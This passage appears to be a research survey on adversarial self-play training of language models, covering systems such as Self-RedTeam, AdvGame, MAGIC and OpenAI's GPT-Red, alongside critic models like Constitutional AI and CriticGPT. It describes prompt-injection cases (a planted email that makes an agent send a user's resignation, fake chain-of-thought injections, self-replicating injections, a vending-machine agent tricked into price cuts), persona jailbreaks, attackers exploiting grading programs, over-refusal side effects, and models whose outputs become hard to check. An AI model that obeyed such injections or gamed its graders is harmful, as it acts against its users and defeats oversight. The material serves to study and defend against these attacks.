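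The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the judge and the test set-up alone can move the figure by 17 points. The same untrained model starts anywhere from 69.6% to 86.4%. Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and MAGIC also took their training seeds from the plain requests in WildJailbreak, so its attacks are fairly close to what they trained on, while AdvGRPO took its harmful goals from another collection.

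After training, every defender in the table answered fewer harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The drop was much larger when Paulus and colleagues applied AdvGame to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which went from answering 98.8% of these prompts to 69.9%.

Outside tests failed to reproduce at least one of the published gains. Liu and colleagues report that Self-RedTeam cut the success rate of persona attacks, which tell the 7-billion-parameter model to act as an AI without rules, from 39.0% to 22.2%. Paulus and colleagues tested the released model and measured 36.3% both before and after training. Wen and colleagues measured 32.7% before and 32.3% after. The released model may not be the one that produced the published figures, or the judges used in these studies may score responses to these prompts differently.

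### How much a learning attacker adds

All four systems change several things at once, so their overall results do not show whether the attacker has to keep learning. Three of the groups tested this by training a defender without a learning attacker, and they got conflicting results.

In the Self-RedTeam experiments, self-play worked better than training the defender alone. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded 37.2% of the time after self-play and 50.5% after defender-only training. Liu and colleagues describe the defender trained alone as trained on static attacks, but the training prompts they list for it are plain requests with no jailbreak. Much of the gain could therefore come from training on disguised requests, whether or not the attacker adapts.

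AdvGame provides a better comparison because its fixed attacker does rewrite the seeds. That attacker learns the required output format but not how to make attacks succeed. Training the defender against a learning attacker instead cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 16.6% to 8.5%, but made almost no difference on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests with ready-made attacks (5.1% against 4.7%).

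Two other parts of AdvGame mattered more. When the judge scored answers one at a time instead of comparing them, the HarmBench figure rose to 14.1%. AdvGame also generates its training attacks and answers with a running average of each model's recent parameters. Without this averaging, the figures rose to 19.9% on HarmBench and 49.5% on WildJailbreak. Paulus and colleagues suggest that models trained without averaging overfit to recent changes. The two-tactic game has the same weakness because each side responds only to the latest move.

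In MAGIC, by contrast, the defender resisted attacks better when its trained attacker was frozen. WildJailbreak's attacks then succeeded 12.7% of the time, compared with 19.8% when the attacker kept learning. But the defender trained against the frozen attacker answered only 81.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test of over-refusal, while the one trained against the learning attacker answered 94.5%. On ordinary instructions, the frozen attacker's defender won 23.5% of comparisons with a reference model, and the learning attacker's defender won 33.2%. In this system, the learning attacker mainly made the defender less inclined to refuse. One possible reason is that the attacker also gets better at making harmless requests look suspicious, which gives the defender practice in answering them.

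A learning attacker therefore looks useful, but none of these comparisons shows that it is the main source of a defender's robustness.

### Weak, overwhelming and repetitive attackers

An attacker that loses every round is no more useful than a fixed one. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that if both models start untrained, the defender soon dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Without the attacker's head start, WildJailbreak's attacks succeeded on average 32.1% of the time after training, compared with 21.8% for the full method. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because the three runs without the head start varied so much (a standard deviation of 16.9 points). A larger attacker also seemed to help. The attack success rate was 21.2% for the defender trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker and 31.7% for the one trained against a 7-billion-parameter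 attacker, but each was trained only once.

An attacker that wins every round is also a problem, because a defender that always fails has no better answer to learn from. In *AgentSafeEvo*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) address this for agents that use tools. Their attacker writes a whole task, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the data the tools return. The defender tries each task several times, gaining or losing one point for safety and one for doing the legitimate part of the task. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average score.

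That reward is highest for tasks the defender always fails. To compensate, the system gives task $i$ a weight

$$w_i = 1+\lambda\,\frac{\sigma_i-\bar\sigma}{\max_j|\sigma_j-\bar\sigma|},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the defender's scores on the task, $\bar\sigma$ is the average over tasks written from the same seed, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the defender scores −2 on every attempt at one task and splits evenly between +2 and −2 on another. The standard deviations are 0 and 2, so the weights are $1-\lambda$ and $1+\lambda$. The unbeatable task still earns the attacker more reward, but it now has less influence on what the attacker learns.

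Repetition is harder to fix. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker almost always presented its request as research for a thriller or crime novel. They tried two remedies that act on the randomness of the attacker's word choices:

- A bonus for less predictable wording made the attacks slightly more varied, but cut their success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. Most of the new variety was in the surface framing, with a documentary or a training course in place of the novel.
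- A method that balances the updates which raise randomness against those which lower it kept the randomness steady and left the attacks as repetitive as before.

Bullwinkel and colleagues think the attacker needs a reward for new strategies, which neither method provides. Persona attacks still succeeded 24.0% of the time against their better defender, and they suspect this is because the attacker used a narrow range of strategies. They also stop training once the attacker's reward levels off, because further training may overfit the defender to the few strategies it keeps seeing.

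Self-RedTeam's attacker stayed more varied. No tactic accounted for more than 30% of its attacks, while the attacker trained against a frozen defender used one tactic 86.3% of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues report narrowing in joint training as well, but they made their detailed measurements on attackers trained against GPT-4.1, which stayed fixed, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to. Those measurements match what Liu and colleagues saw with a frozen defender, but do not show how much a learning defender helps.

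### One set of weights or two

Self-RedTeam trains one model to both attack and defend, with different instructions for each role. This needs no more GPU memory than training the defender alone but takes 44% to 48% more time, because the model also has to write the attacks. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), which describes a similar system, argues that the conflicting training pressures on the shared parameters are an advantage because they force the model to become both an inventive attacker and a robust defender.

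Wen and colleagues see using one model as both attacker and defender as a defect, because an update that improves the attacker also changes the parameters the defender depends on. Paulus and colleagues add that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender. That seems too strong, since disguising a harmful request is a different skill from fulfilling it. But sharing a model does mean that the released model contains a trained attacker, which a developer with two models could keep private. A model trained to refuse may also refuse to write attacks. For this reason, Paulus and colleagues used a version of Llama with its refusals removed as the attacker in their Llama experiments.

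Liu and colleagues found it critical to normalise the attacker's and defender's rewards separately so that a single model playing both roles could learn from opposite signals. This difficulty does not show that sharing a model makes the defender weaker.

Comparisons of finished systems do not settle the matter either. The version of AdvGame closest to Self-RedTeam uses GRPO and scores each answer on its own. Attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded 22.3% of the time against it and 41.1% against Self-RedTeam, but on HarmBench the rates were close, at 14.9% and 16.8%. Unlike Self-RedTeam, this version gives the attacker and defender separate weights and goals that are not exact opposites, so the gap can't be attributed to the weights alone. None of these groups reports a test that changes only whether the two share weights.

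*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with Self-RedTeam, takes a middle course. It freezes one shared model and trains a small set of additional parameters, called an adapter, for each role. The roles then share general knowledge but cannot overwrite each other's training. The attackers spread a harmful goal over several turns, each of which looks innocent alone. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, such attacks on WildJailbreak goals succeeded 15.4% of the time before the defender's training and 7.3% after it, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.4% to 6.7%.

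### What the equilibrium guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every prompt safely. In the game they analyse, an unsafe answer scores −1 and a safe one scores 0 or more, with 0 for a bare refusal. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that at equilibrium some prompt still draws an unsafe answer.
2. An attacker could send only that prompt and hold the defender to −1.
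3. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well as that, so the defender is already scoring −1.
4. The defender could score at least 0 by refusing everything. It would gain by switching, so this was not an equilibrium.

The theorem assumes that the defender can refuse and that refusal always counts as safe. The defender in the two-tactic game cannot refuse, so that game's equilibrium, at which 45% of attacks succeed, does not contradict the theorem. La Malfa and colleagues show that if the score covers only harm, a defender that refuses every request is also at equilibrium. Safety at equilibrium therefore does not guarantee usefulness, which has to come from the harmless seeds and the rewards for answering them.

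The proof also assumes that the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt, while a language model usually picks its answers at random from many possibilities. If a defender answers a prompt unsafely 10% of the time and scores +1 the rest of the time, it averages +0.8 on that prompt, so an attacker may gain nothing by sending it. Wen and colleagues raise this objection and use a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender must give its best possible answer to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends, so every answer it might give is safe. This result assumes that training reaches the stricter equilibrium, which is no more certain than reaching the original one.

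Both guarantees define safety by the judge's score. If the judge passes a harmful answer, the game neither penalizes the defender nor rewards the attacker, so the mistake is not corrected. Wen and colleagues' results suggest how much the choice of judge can matter. They tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on plain HarmBench requests before and after MAGIC training. The share of requests judged successful fell from 25.0% to 1.9% with Qwen3Guard as the judge, but only from 25.6% to 13.4% with GPT-4o.

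MAGIC used Qwen3Guard as its judge in training, so overfitting to that judge is an obvious possible explanation for the gap. It can't be the whole explanation, because Self-RedTeam trained with WildGuard and shows a similar gap in the same tests, 4.7% against 19.4%. The two tests may also have differed in more than the judge. Liu and colleagues have some evidence that their gains are real. A model they trained with Qwen3Guard also improved when WildGuard scored it, and a third judge measured the reductions against PAIR.

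The other condition is that training reaches equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues say the theorem does not guarantee. The theorem also covers only attackers that obey the rules of the game, such as the required output format. In training, the defender eventually answered its own attacker harmlessly nearly 100% of the time. But WildJailbreak's attacks still succeeded 48.9% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter model, as scored by WildGuard, the judge used in training. At the theorem's equilibrium, natural-language attacks like these should almost never succeed. The defender had learned to beat the attacker it trained against, but that attacker had not found many of the attacks that still worked.

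## GPT-Red, OpenAI's self-play attacker for production models

The systems in the previous section trained open models, most of them small. OpenAI's attacker, GPT-Red, also learns through self-play, against a group of defenders, and OpenAI then uses its attacks to train production models such as GPT-5.6. Nearly all public information about GPT-Red comes from OpenAI, mainly from a paper and a shorter blog post that Wallace and colleagues published in July 2026.

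### The Atlas attacker

In December 2025 OpenAI described a precursor to GPT-Red, an attacker model that it had trained by reinforcement learning to find prompt injections that work on the agent in ChatGPT Atlas. Atlas is a web browser, and its built-in agent reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. Before settling on an attack, the attacker could send a draft to a simulator, which ran the agent on it and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revised the draft and tried again. OpenAI does not show that reasoning to users, so its attacker had an advantage over outsiders, and OpenAI hoped this would help it find weaknesses first.

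Earlier automated attackers mostly produced simple failures, such as getting an agent to output a particular string. This attacker could steer an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While doing so, the agent comes across a planted email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. Some of the attacker's strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports.

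One new class of attack led to a security update. OpenAI trained the agent against the attacker, prioritizing attacks that still worked, and rolled out the retrained model to all Atlas users along with stronger external safeguards. The announcement shows that adversarial training with a learned attacker had reached a released product, but it doesn't show how much the training helped, because it gives no success rates from before or after the update.

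OpenAI also wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported that outside experts described the risks as "a feature not a bug". A browser agent is useful because it acts on what it reads, and attackers exploit the same ability.

### What the attacker may change and see

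Wallace and colleagues limit GPT-Red to changes an outsider could realistically make, because an attacker that could rewrite anything would win easily and teach the defender little about real threats. In an agent's task, GPT-Red may alter one tool response or a small set of unimportant files. If the agent searches the web, for example, GPT-Red can replace one search result, but it cannot change how the search tool works or edit the user's standing instructions.

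GPT-Red usually receives the user's latest message and the original text it will alter. It also gets a goal, such as extracting simulated private data, running untrusted code or deleting a directory. It can query the defender a limited number of times, and after a query it sometimes receives the defender's whole run, often with the probabilities the defender assigned to its tokens. Wallace and colleagues call this black-box access because GPT-Red never gets the defender's weights. Most outsiders would still have less access than this, so GPT-Red is a demanding opponent but an imperfect model of a real attacker.

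To test a draft attack, GPT-Red writes it to a file and passes the file to a tool. The tool inserts the draft in the permitted place, runs the defender and returns the result with comments from judge models. GPT-Red can then edit the file and try again. It can also write programs that generate many variants and test them in parallel. In one exercise, it worked out a secret PIN by narrowing the possibilities with each query.

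In the experiment mentioned in the first section, the advantage of building on earlier attempts grew with the number of queries. This favours a developer with a lot of computing power, because its attacker can make more queries than most outsiders can.

### The training loop

GPT-Red and its defenders all start as reasoning models. Each round of training then has seven steps:

1. The system selects a task, consisting of a conversation, a set of files and one of the defenders.
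2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in a tool response, and gives the attacker a goal and the information it is allowed to have.
3. The attacker tests drafts on the defender and submits a final attack. The system discards the test runs.
4. Programs and judge models check that the attack obeys the rules. An invalid attack earns a reward of zero.
5. The system inserts the final attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
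6. The system computes the rewards.
7. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker and the defender.

Step 4 checks validity because a model rewarded for successful attacks will also learn to cheat. For instance, the system may require an altered tool response to keep its normal format or stay under a certain length. For jailbreaks, it rejects conversations that no plausible user would have. It also rejects attacks in which the user supplies the forbidden material and only asks the model to translate or reword it, because the answer would give the user no new information.

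For indirect injections, the attacker earns its reward by reaching its goal with a valid attack, while the defender earns its reward only if it ignores the injection and completes the user's task. In the recipe example, if the agent leaves out the flour but fails to write the summary, neither side earns its reward. The attacker therefore earns no reward for merely confusing the defender.

For direct injections, by contrast, a program usually checks whether the defender has broken a rule in a higher-ranking message, such as a rule never to reveal a PIN, and the rewards are often symmetric. This allows attacks that exploit the rule or the checking program. In one case, the rule banned Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the program counted as a violation. In another, the defender had to write valid data in a certain format, and the attacker asked for so many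 nested levels that the defender was likely to miscount its brackets. That is a real mistake, but it has little to do with obeying the wrong person. OpenAI later improved the grading of these tasks to remove ambiguities and make the grader harder to exploit.

In jailbreak tasks, a judge model gives a graded score for how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful possible answer. The attacker tries to raise this score, and the defender tries to lower it.

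### Many defenders and many tasks

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as the attackers in the two previous sections did. To prevent this, He and colleagues and the PIPETTE researchers rewarded new techniques, while Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against multiple defenders. If the defenders have different weaknesses, no single attack works on all of them, and the attacker has to find what works on each.

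They tested this by training an attacker against nine frozen defenders and then trying the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. Many did not transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to adapt to its opponent. The evidence of variety in the finished GPT-Red's attacks is weaker, because Wallace and colleagues judged variety by reading the attacks and did not report a measure like Tava's ratio or the count of techniques in *AutoPI*.

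Variety also depends on the tasks. Writing thousands of realistic attack scenarios by hand would be slow, so Wallace and colleagues converted tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models' ordinary abilities. The system runs the original task, interrupts it when the agent is about to read outside content, and lets the attacker alter that content. The converted tasks cover web browsing, email and calendars, calls to developers' own software tools, and programming. OpenAI can convert ordinary training tasks in new fields the same way as it adds them. For direct injections, the team expanded IH-Challenge, an earlier OpenAI collection of tasks with conflicting instructions.

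GPT-Red has an image generator for tasks that require the attack to be an image, such as an advertisement on a web page or a scanned receipt. If it replaces an image that the agent needs, the new image must preserve the relevant facts so that the agent can still complete the user's task.

### Self-play compared with fixed attackers

Wallace and colleagues tested the value of self-play in a smaller experiment with direct injections. The defender was a small model in the GPT-5 series, and the attacker started as an internal model that does not refuse harmful requests. They trained defenders against three kinds of attacker:

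- a frozen model with a prompt telling it to attack
- the same kind of frozen model with the tool for testing drafts
- an attacker that learned through self-play

The self-play attacker's defender improved fastest on held-out tests and ended up the most robust.

This experiment changes two things at once, because neither frozen attacker had been trained to attack. The defender may have gained from facing a trained attacker, from facing one that kept adapting, or from both. Training a defender against a strong attacker that had finished learning would help separate these effects. Paulus et al. and Wen et al. made comparisons of that kind on smaller models and got mixed results. Wallace et al. trained some attackers against defenders that were not learning, and found that those attackers repeated themselves more and did worse against unfamiliar defenders. That is evidence that self-play makes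 better attackers, but it doesn't show whether self-play makes better defenders.

OpenAI also checked whether training cycled through the same tactics, as in the two-tactic game, by playing saved copies of the attacker and defender from several stages against one another. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender, so the attacker had not forgotten old tactics as it learned new ones. During training, the attack success rate repeatedly rose as the attacker found a new strategy and fell as the defender learned to resist it. Simple attempts to override the system's instructions appeared early, and more complex attacks came later. One of these is the fake chain-of-thought attack, in which injected text resembles the defender's own reasoning so that the defender treats it as a conclusion it has already reached.

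### From GPT-Red to GPT-5.6

OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play. The full-scale run began with GPT-5.5 as the attacker and used earlier OpenAI models, up to and including GPT-5.5, as defenders. GPT-5.6 was not involved. The run also included some ordinary training to keep GPT-Red good at following instructions. It used about as much compute as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a recent production model in the GPT-5 series. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest safety training run ever documented, but they give no absolute figure for its compute.

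In the second stage, OpenAI used the finished GPT-Red to generate prompt injections and added them to the many other tasks in GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. For the production model, this is closer to training on collected attack prompts than to the joint training described in the previous section, though the attacks differ in quality and in how many GPT-Red can supply. The attacker and production models adapt to each other between generations. OpenAI expects more robust GPT models to be better opponents for training the next attacker, whose attacks will then help train later models.

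Keeping the attacker separate also avoids a drawback of systems like Self-RedTeam, whose released model contains a trained attacker. OpenAI has not released GPT-Red, and Wallace and colleagues say in the blog post that this keeps its malicious abilities away from real attackers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, described the attacker as working too well to release. The decision is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from running GPT-Red against other models or repeating OpenAI's tests.

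OpenAI's two accounts differ on when it began using the method to train production models. In the paper, Wallace and colleagues say they had used precursors of GPT-Red in training every production model since GPT-5.2, but in the blog post they say since GPT-5.3.

The difference affects how much improvement can be attributed to the method. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a test of known injection attacks delivered through connected services such as email. GPT-5.1 withstood 64.9% of them and GPT-5.2 withstood 97.1%. An early attacker may have contributed to that increase if the paper's date is right, but not if the blog post's date is right. GPT-5.1 is the safest baseline because both accounts agree that it came before the precursors, although OpenAI made many other changes between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6.

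### How strong the attacker is

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with human attackers by recreating the scenarios of a 2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training, and the target model was GPT-5.1. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

Part of that gap comes from the tool for testing drafts. Without special training as an attacker, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without access to the defender, and much better when it could test and revise its attacks. GPT-Red did better still, so its training also helped. Wallace and colleagues caution that the result does not mean GPT-Red is better than people at red teaming in general, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.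 The competition scenarios fixed the goal and the place for the attack in advance, so they did not test the ability to find new ones.

In two other exercises, GPT-Red attacked working agents. One agent ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and was built by Andon Labs. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The other was a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini, from which the attacker tried to extract data in ten scenarios. GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 progressed at a similar rate on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

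### How robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI's main results are hard to compare because they count different things:

| Test | Result | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red and people attacking GPT-5.1 in the competition scenarios | 84% and 13% | Scenarios in which the attacker found a working attack |
| GPT-Red attacking GPT-5.6 in the same kind of scenario | Under 4% | Attempts that succeeded |
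| GPT-Red's direct injections against GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | Attempts that succeeded |
| Indirect injections held out of GPT-5.6's training | From just over 50% to 89% | Average rate at which GPT-5.6 withstood the attacks, by test set |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | 5.2% for GPT-5.1, 95.9% for GPT-5.6 | Attacks withstood |
| Human-written attacks from the 2025 competition | 100% for GPT-5.6 | Attacks withstood, after correcting one grading error |

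In the first two rows, the 84% figure counts scenarios and the under-4% figure counts attempts, so the two can't be compared directly. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI defines the second measure as the number of successful attacks divided by the total number of queries to the defender. If an attacker made 25 queries in each of ten scenarios and succeeded only on the last query in each, its success rate per attempt would be 10 out of 250, or 4%, even though it had broken every scenario.

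That is an extreme case, and GPT-5.6 probably did much better. The attack success rate per attempt fell steadily from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6, so the models did improve by OpenAI's own test. But someone deploying an agent would learn more from the share of scenarios that GPT-Red can still break given repeated attempts.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives per-attempt success rates for indirect injections of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Sol is the flagship, so greater capability did not bring greater robustness here. Its rate for indirect injections is about 75 times its rate for direct ones. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be about 5% for direct injections and 98% for indirect ones. These are rough estimates, but a per-attempt rate of a few percent is still a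 serious weakness for an agent that reads a lot of untrusted text.

The held-out results look worse because Wallace and colleagues made the tests hard on purpose. They ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often each one worked against a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset in each field and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each held-out set, so some of what it learned carried over, but on at least one set close to half the attacks may still have worked. Some apparent failures are probably grading errors, since Wallace and colleagues say that noise and ambiguity sometimes prevent any model from reaching 100%.

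GPT-5.6's perfect score on the human-written attacks shows that it resists those attacks, but not that it would resist new ones from the same people. People wrote the attacks for a competition in 2025 that targeted other models, and OpenAI replayed them without giving anyone a chance to revise them against GPT-5.6.

OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5.6 had become more robust by doing less. In the blog post, Wallace and colleagues report that its normal capabilities were unaffected and that targeted tests found no sign that it was refusing legitimate requests by default. The post gives no over-refusal rates, so readers can't compare any loss with the losses of a few percentage points or more in the research systems.

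### The same attacker in training and testing

A weakness of many of the tests is that GPT-Red or a close relative wrote both the training and test attacks. GPT-5.6 had not seen the test scenarios, but it had trained against an attacker with the same habits. If GPT-Red never tries a certain kind of attack, GPT-5.6 isn't trained against it and the test doesn't reveal the gap. Self-RedTeam's defender had this kind of gap, since it learned to beat its own attacker but not an outside collection of attacks.

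Results on attacks other than GPT-Red's make it unlikely that GPT-5.6 learned only to recognise GPT-Red's style. On a test of known injections in search results and software tools, the defender's success rate was 69.7% for GPT-5.4 and 91.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the system card. Wallace and colleagues also saw gains on Tensor Trust, an older collection of attacks written by people for an online game. However, none of these results isolates GPT-Red's contribution, because Wallace and colleagues do not report a version of GPT-5.6 trained without its attacks.

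Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and attacks that use images. On OpenAI's test of multi-turn jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5, with none of the large gains seen for prompt injection. One would expect this difference if GPT-Red's training caused the prompt injection gains, but the evidence is weak because OpenAI was still revising the jailbreak test and described the results as directional.

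OpenAI points out that its tests are harsher than real use in one respect, because they leave out its products' external safeguards. TechRepublic notes that the percentages come from OpenAI's own evaluation and do not measure the probability of a breach in a real product, and it calls for independent testing. It also argues that the damage from a successful injection depends largely on what the agent has permission to do, and recommends human approval for payments, data exports and destructive actions. A company can impose these limits without knowing how robust the model is.

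### GPT-Red and the GPT-6 models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the model's training as a further scaling of the GPT-Red approach. Using the GPT-Red tests introduced with GPT-5.6, OpenAI found that per-query robustness to indirect injections rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra. The failure rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Robustness to direct injections reached 99.99%.

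Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, ran an outside evaluation with OpenAI and found a smaller improvement than OpenAI's own result. It used 1,810 selected attacks from its own competitions and estimated the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at each scenario. The estimates were 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra, roughly a threefold reduction. If the attempts were independent, the rates per attempt would be about 2.1% and 0.6%, still only a three-and-a-half-fold reduction, so counting 15 attempts together does not explain the difference from OpenAI's result. Astra probably improved more against GPT-Red because it had trained on that kind of attack. The version of Astra that Gray Swan tested also had safeguards enabled, which may account for some of the threefold reduction.

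OpenAI changed its jailbreak tests in a way that partly answers the objection about using the same attacker for training and testing. Half the prompts in its fixed test sets now come from an attacker that supplied no training data, and its multi-turn attackers were also held out and quite different from those used in training. Astra did better than earlier models on both kinds of test. These attackers still belong to OpenAI, but they provide better evidence that robustness carries over to unfamiliar attackers.

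Progress has not been uniform. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers the two GPT-6 models that ChatGPT began using on 7 October. The journalist 鲍 reports in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* that OpenAI used the GPT-Red method for these models too, and that their robustness to indirect injections is 97.13% for Sol and 95.80% for Luna. If the test was the same as in July, Sol's failure rate fell from 3.77% to 2.87%, but Luna's rose from 2.94% to 4.20%. Both remain far behind Astra, so GPT-Red alone does not bring a model to Astra's level.

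In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had also found prompt injections that copy themselves, according to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026). In simulations, agents that read such an injection reproduced it in their own emails and files, where other agents could encounter it. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations and plans to train future models to resist these attacks. Outside commentators recommended that companies also limit which agents can write to shared systems and what their tools can send out.

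## Critic models and the hardening of reward models

Critic models and discriminators judge a model's answers, whereas GPT-Red and earlier attackers write inputs that make the model fail. A judge is useful only if the model can't fool it, and the same is true of the reward model in plain RLHF, so much of the recent work trains the judge as well as the model.

### Constitutional AI

In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model criticises its own answers by a short list of written principles, the constitution. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They started with a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful, and which therefore often complied with harmful requests. The first stage works like this:

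1. The helpful model answers an attack prompt. If the policy forbids revealing the endings of new films, for example, it reveals one.
2. The training program draws one of 16 principles at random and asks the model to criticise its answer by that principle. The model might write that the answer spoils the film.
3. The program asks for a rewrite, and the new answer declines and explains why.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 with freshly drawn principles until it has four rewrites.
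5. Anthropic fine-tunes a pretrained model on all the rewrites, together with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.

Anthropic used 182,831 attack prompts. People had written 42,496 of them in earlier red teaming, and a model generated the rest from examples.

The second stage replaces the human judgements of harm in RLHF with AI judgements. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each attack prompt, and a feedback model answers a multiple-choice question about which one better fits a principle. Anthropic labelled each pair with the feedback model's probabilities, such as 70% for one answer and 30% for the other, which worked much better than all-or-nothing labels. It then trained a preference model (another name for a reward model) on these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The preference model supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

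The attack prompts are the adversarial part, since people and a model chose them to make the assistant fail. The critic is not an opponent in the same sense, because it is the same model that wrote the answer, gets no reward for finding faults, and doesn't learn from the ones it misses. The preference model stays fixed while the assistant trains against it.

The criticism may not contribute much. When Bai and colleagues skipped it and asked directly for a rewrite, small models produced more harmful rewrites, but large models did about as well as they had with it. The 52-billion-parameter model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated. Anthropic kept the step mainly because it makes the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

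Crowdworkers found the finished models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for harm. Part of that result comes from a change in instructions. Anthropic told these crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The workers behind the older training data had picked the more harmless answer, which often rewarded evasion. The older models learned to be evasive from that data and were marked down for it under the new instructions.

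With too much training, the assistant became harsh towards users or added the same reassuring phrases to most of its answers to attack prompts, presumably because the preference model scored both too highly.

Bai and colleagues describe research models trained with principles chosen ad hoc, so their paper doesn't show whether Anthropic trains released Claude models this way. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, does report using a form of self-critique to train its released model Kimi K2.

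### CriticGPT and planted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) introduced CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI trained from a GPT-4 model to find faults in answers, usually computer code. It reads a question and an answer, then quotes passages from the answer and comments on what is wrong with them. OpenAI meant it to help the contractors who rate answers for RLHF, because a contractor who misses a bug rewards the model for writing it.

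Training such a critic on ordinary answers poses the same difficulty. Many contain no serious mistake, and the person rating the critique may not know about the mistakes in the others. So OpenAI had contractors plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. Contractors could then check whether a critique had found the planted bug.

Contractors planted the bugs adversarially, testing each one on an existing critic. OpenAI asked them to make sure that the critic missed each bug at least once in three tries. It didn't strictly enforce this, but the bugs did become noticeably subtler. OpenAI also twice replaced this critic with a newer one, so that the contractors were attacking something closer to the model in training. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the same code. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings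 and used it to train the critic with reinforcement learning, as in RLHF. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

Contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors and more than 80% of the time on planted bugs. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took around 50 minutes per example. By a rough extrapolation, OpenAI would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many planted bugs without the special training.

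The critic also raises false alarms. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, and more likely to include an imaginary one. OpenAI handled this trade-off by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model score} + k \times \text{number of passages criticised},$$

where a larger $k$ gives longer critiques that miss less and invent more. Contractors working with CriticGPT produced fuller critiques than contractors alone and fewer invented bugs than the model alone. McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance would be best for RLHF.

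They also ran the critic over ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of it not code. When the critic named a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second contractors lowered the rating that much in only 6% of cases. The comparison is imperfect because the 24% seems to cover only answers the critic had flagged, and because a confident critique could persuade a contractor of a problem that isn't there. Still, the critic would be useful for picking out answers to recheck even if it didn't make reviewers better at finding faults.

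The comparison that matters most for training is between a chat model trained on critic-assisted ratings and one trained on ordinary ratings. McAleese and colleagues did not run it because it would have cost too much. They used ChatGPT's contractors and data, but they don't report that a released model learned from CriticGPT's work. They suggested that models could take over planting bugs, and in the systems described below, models do write the deceptive examples.

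### Provers that try to fool a checker

A model trained only to reach correct answers can become hard to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, trained a model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only correct final answers. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution got worse at telling its correct solutions from its incorrect ones.

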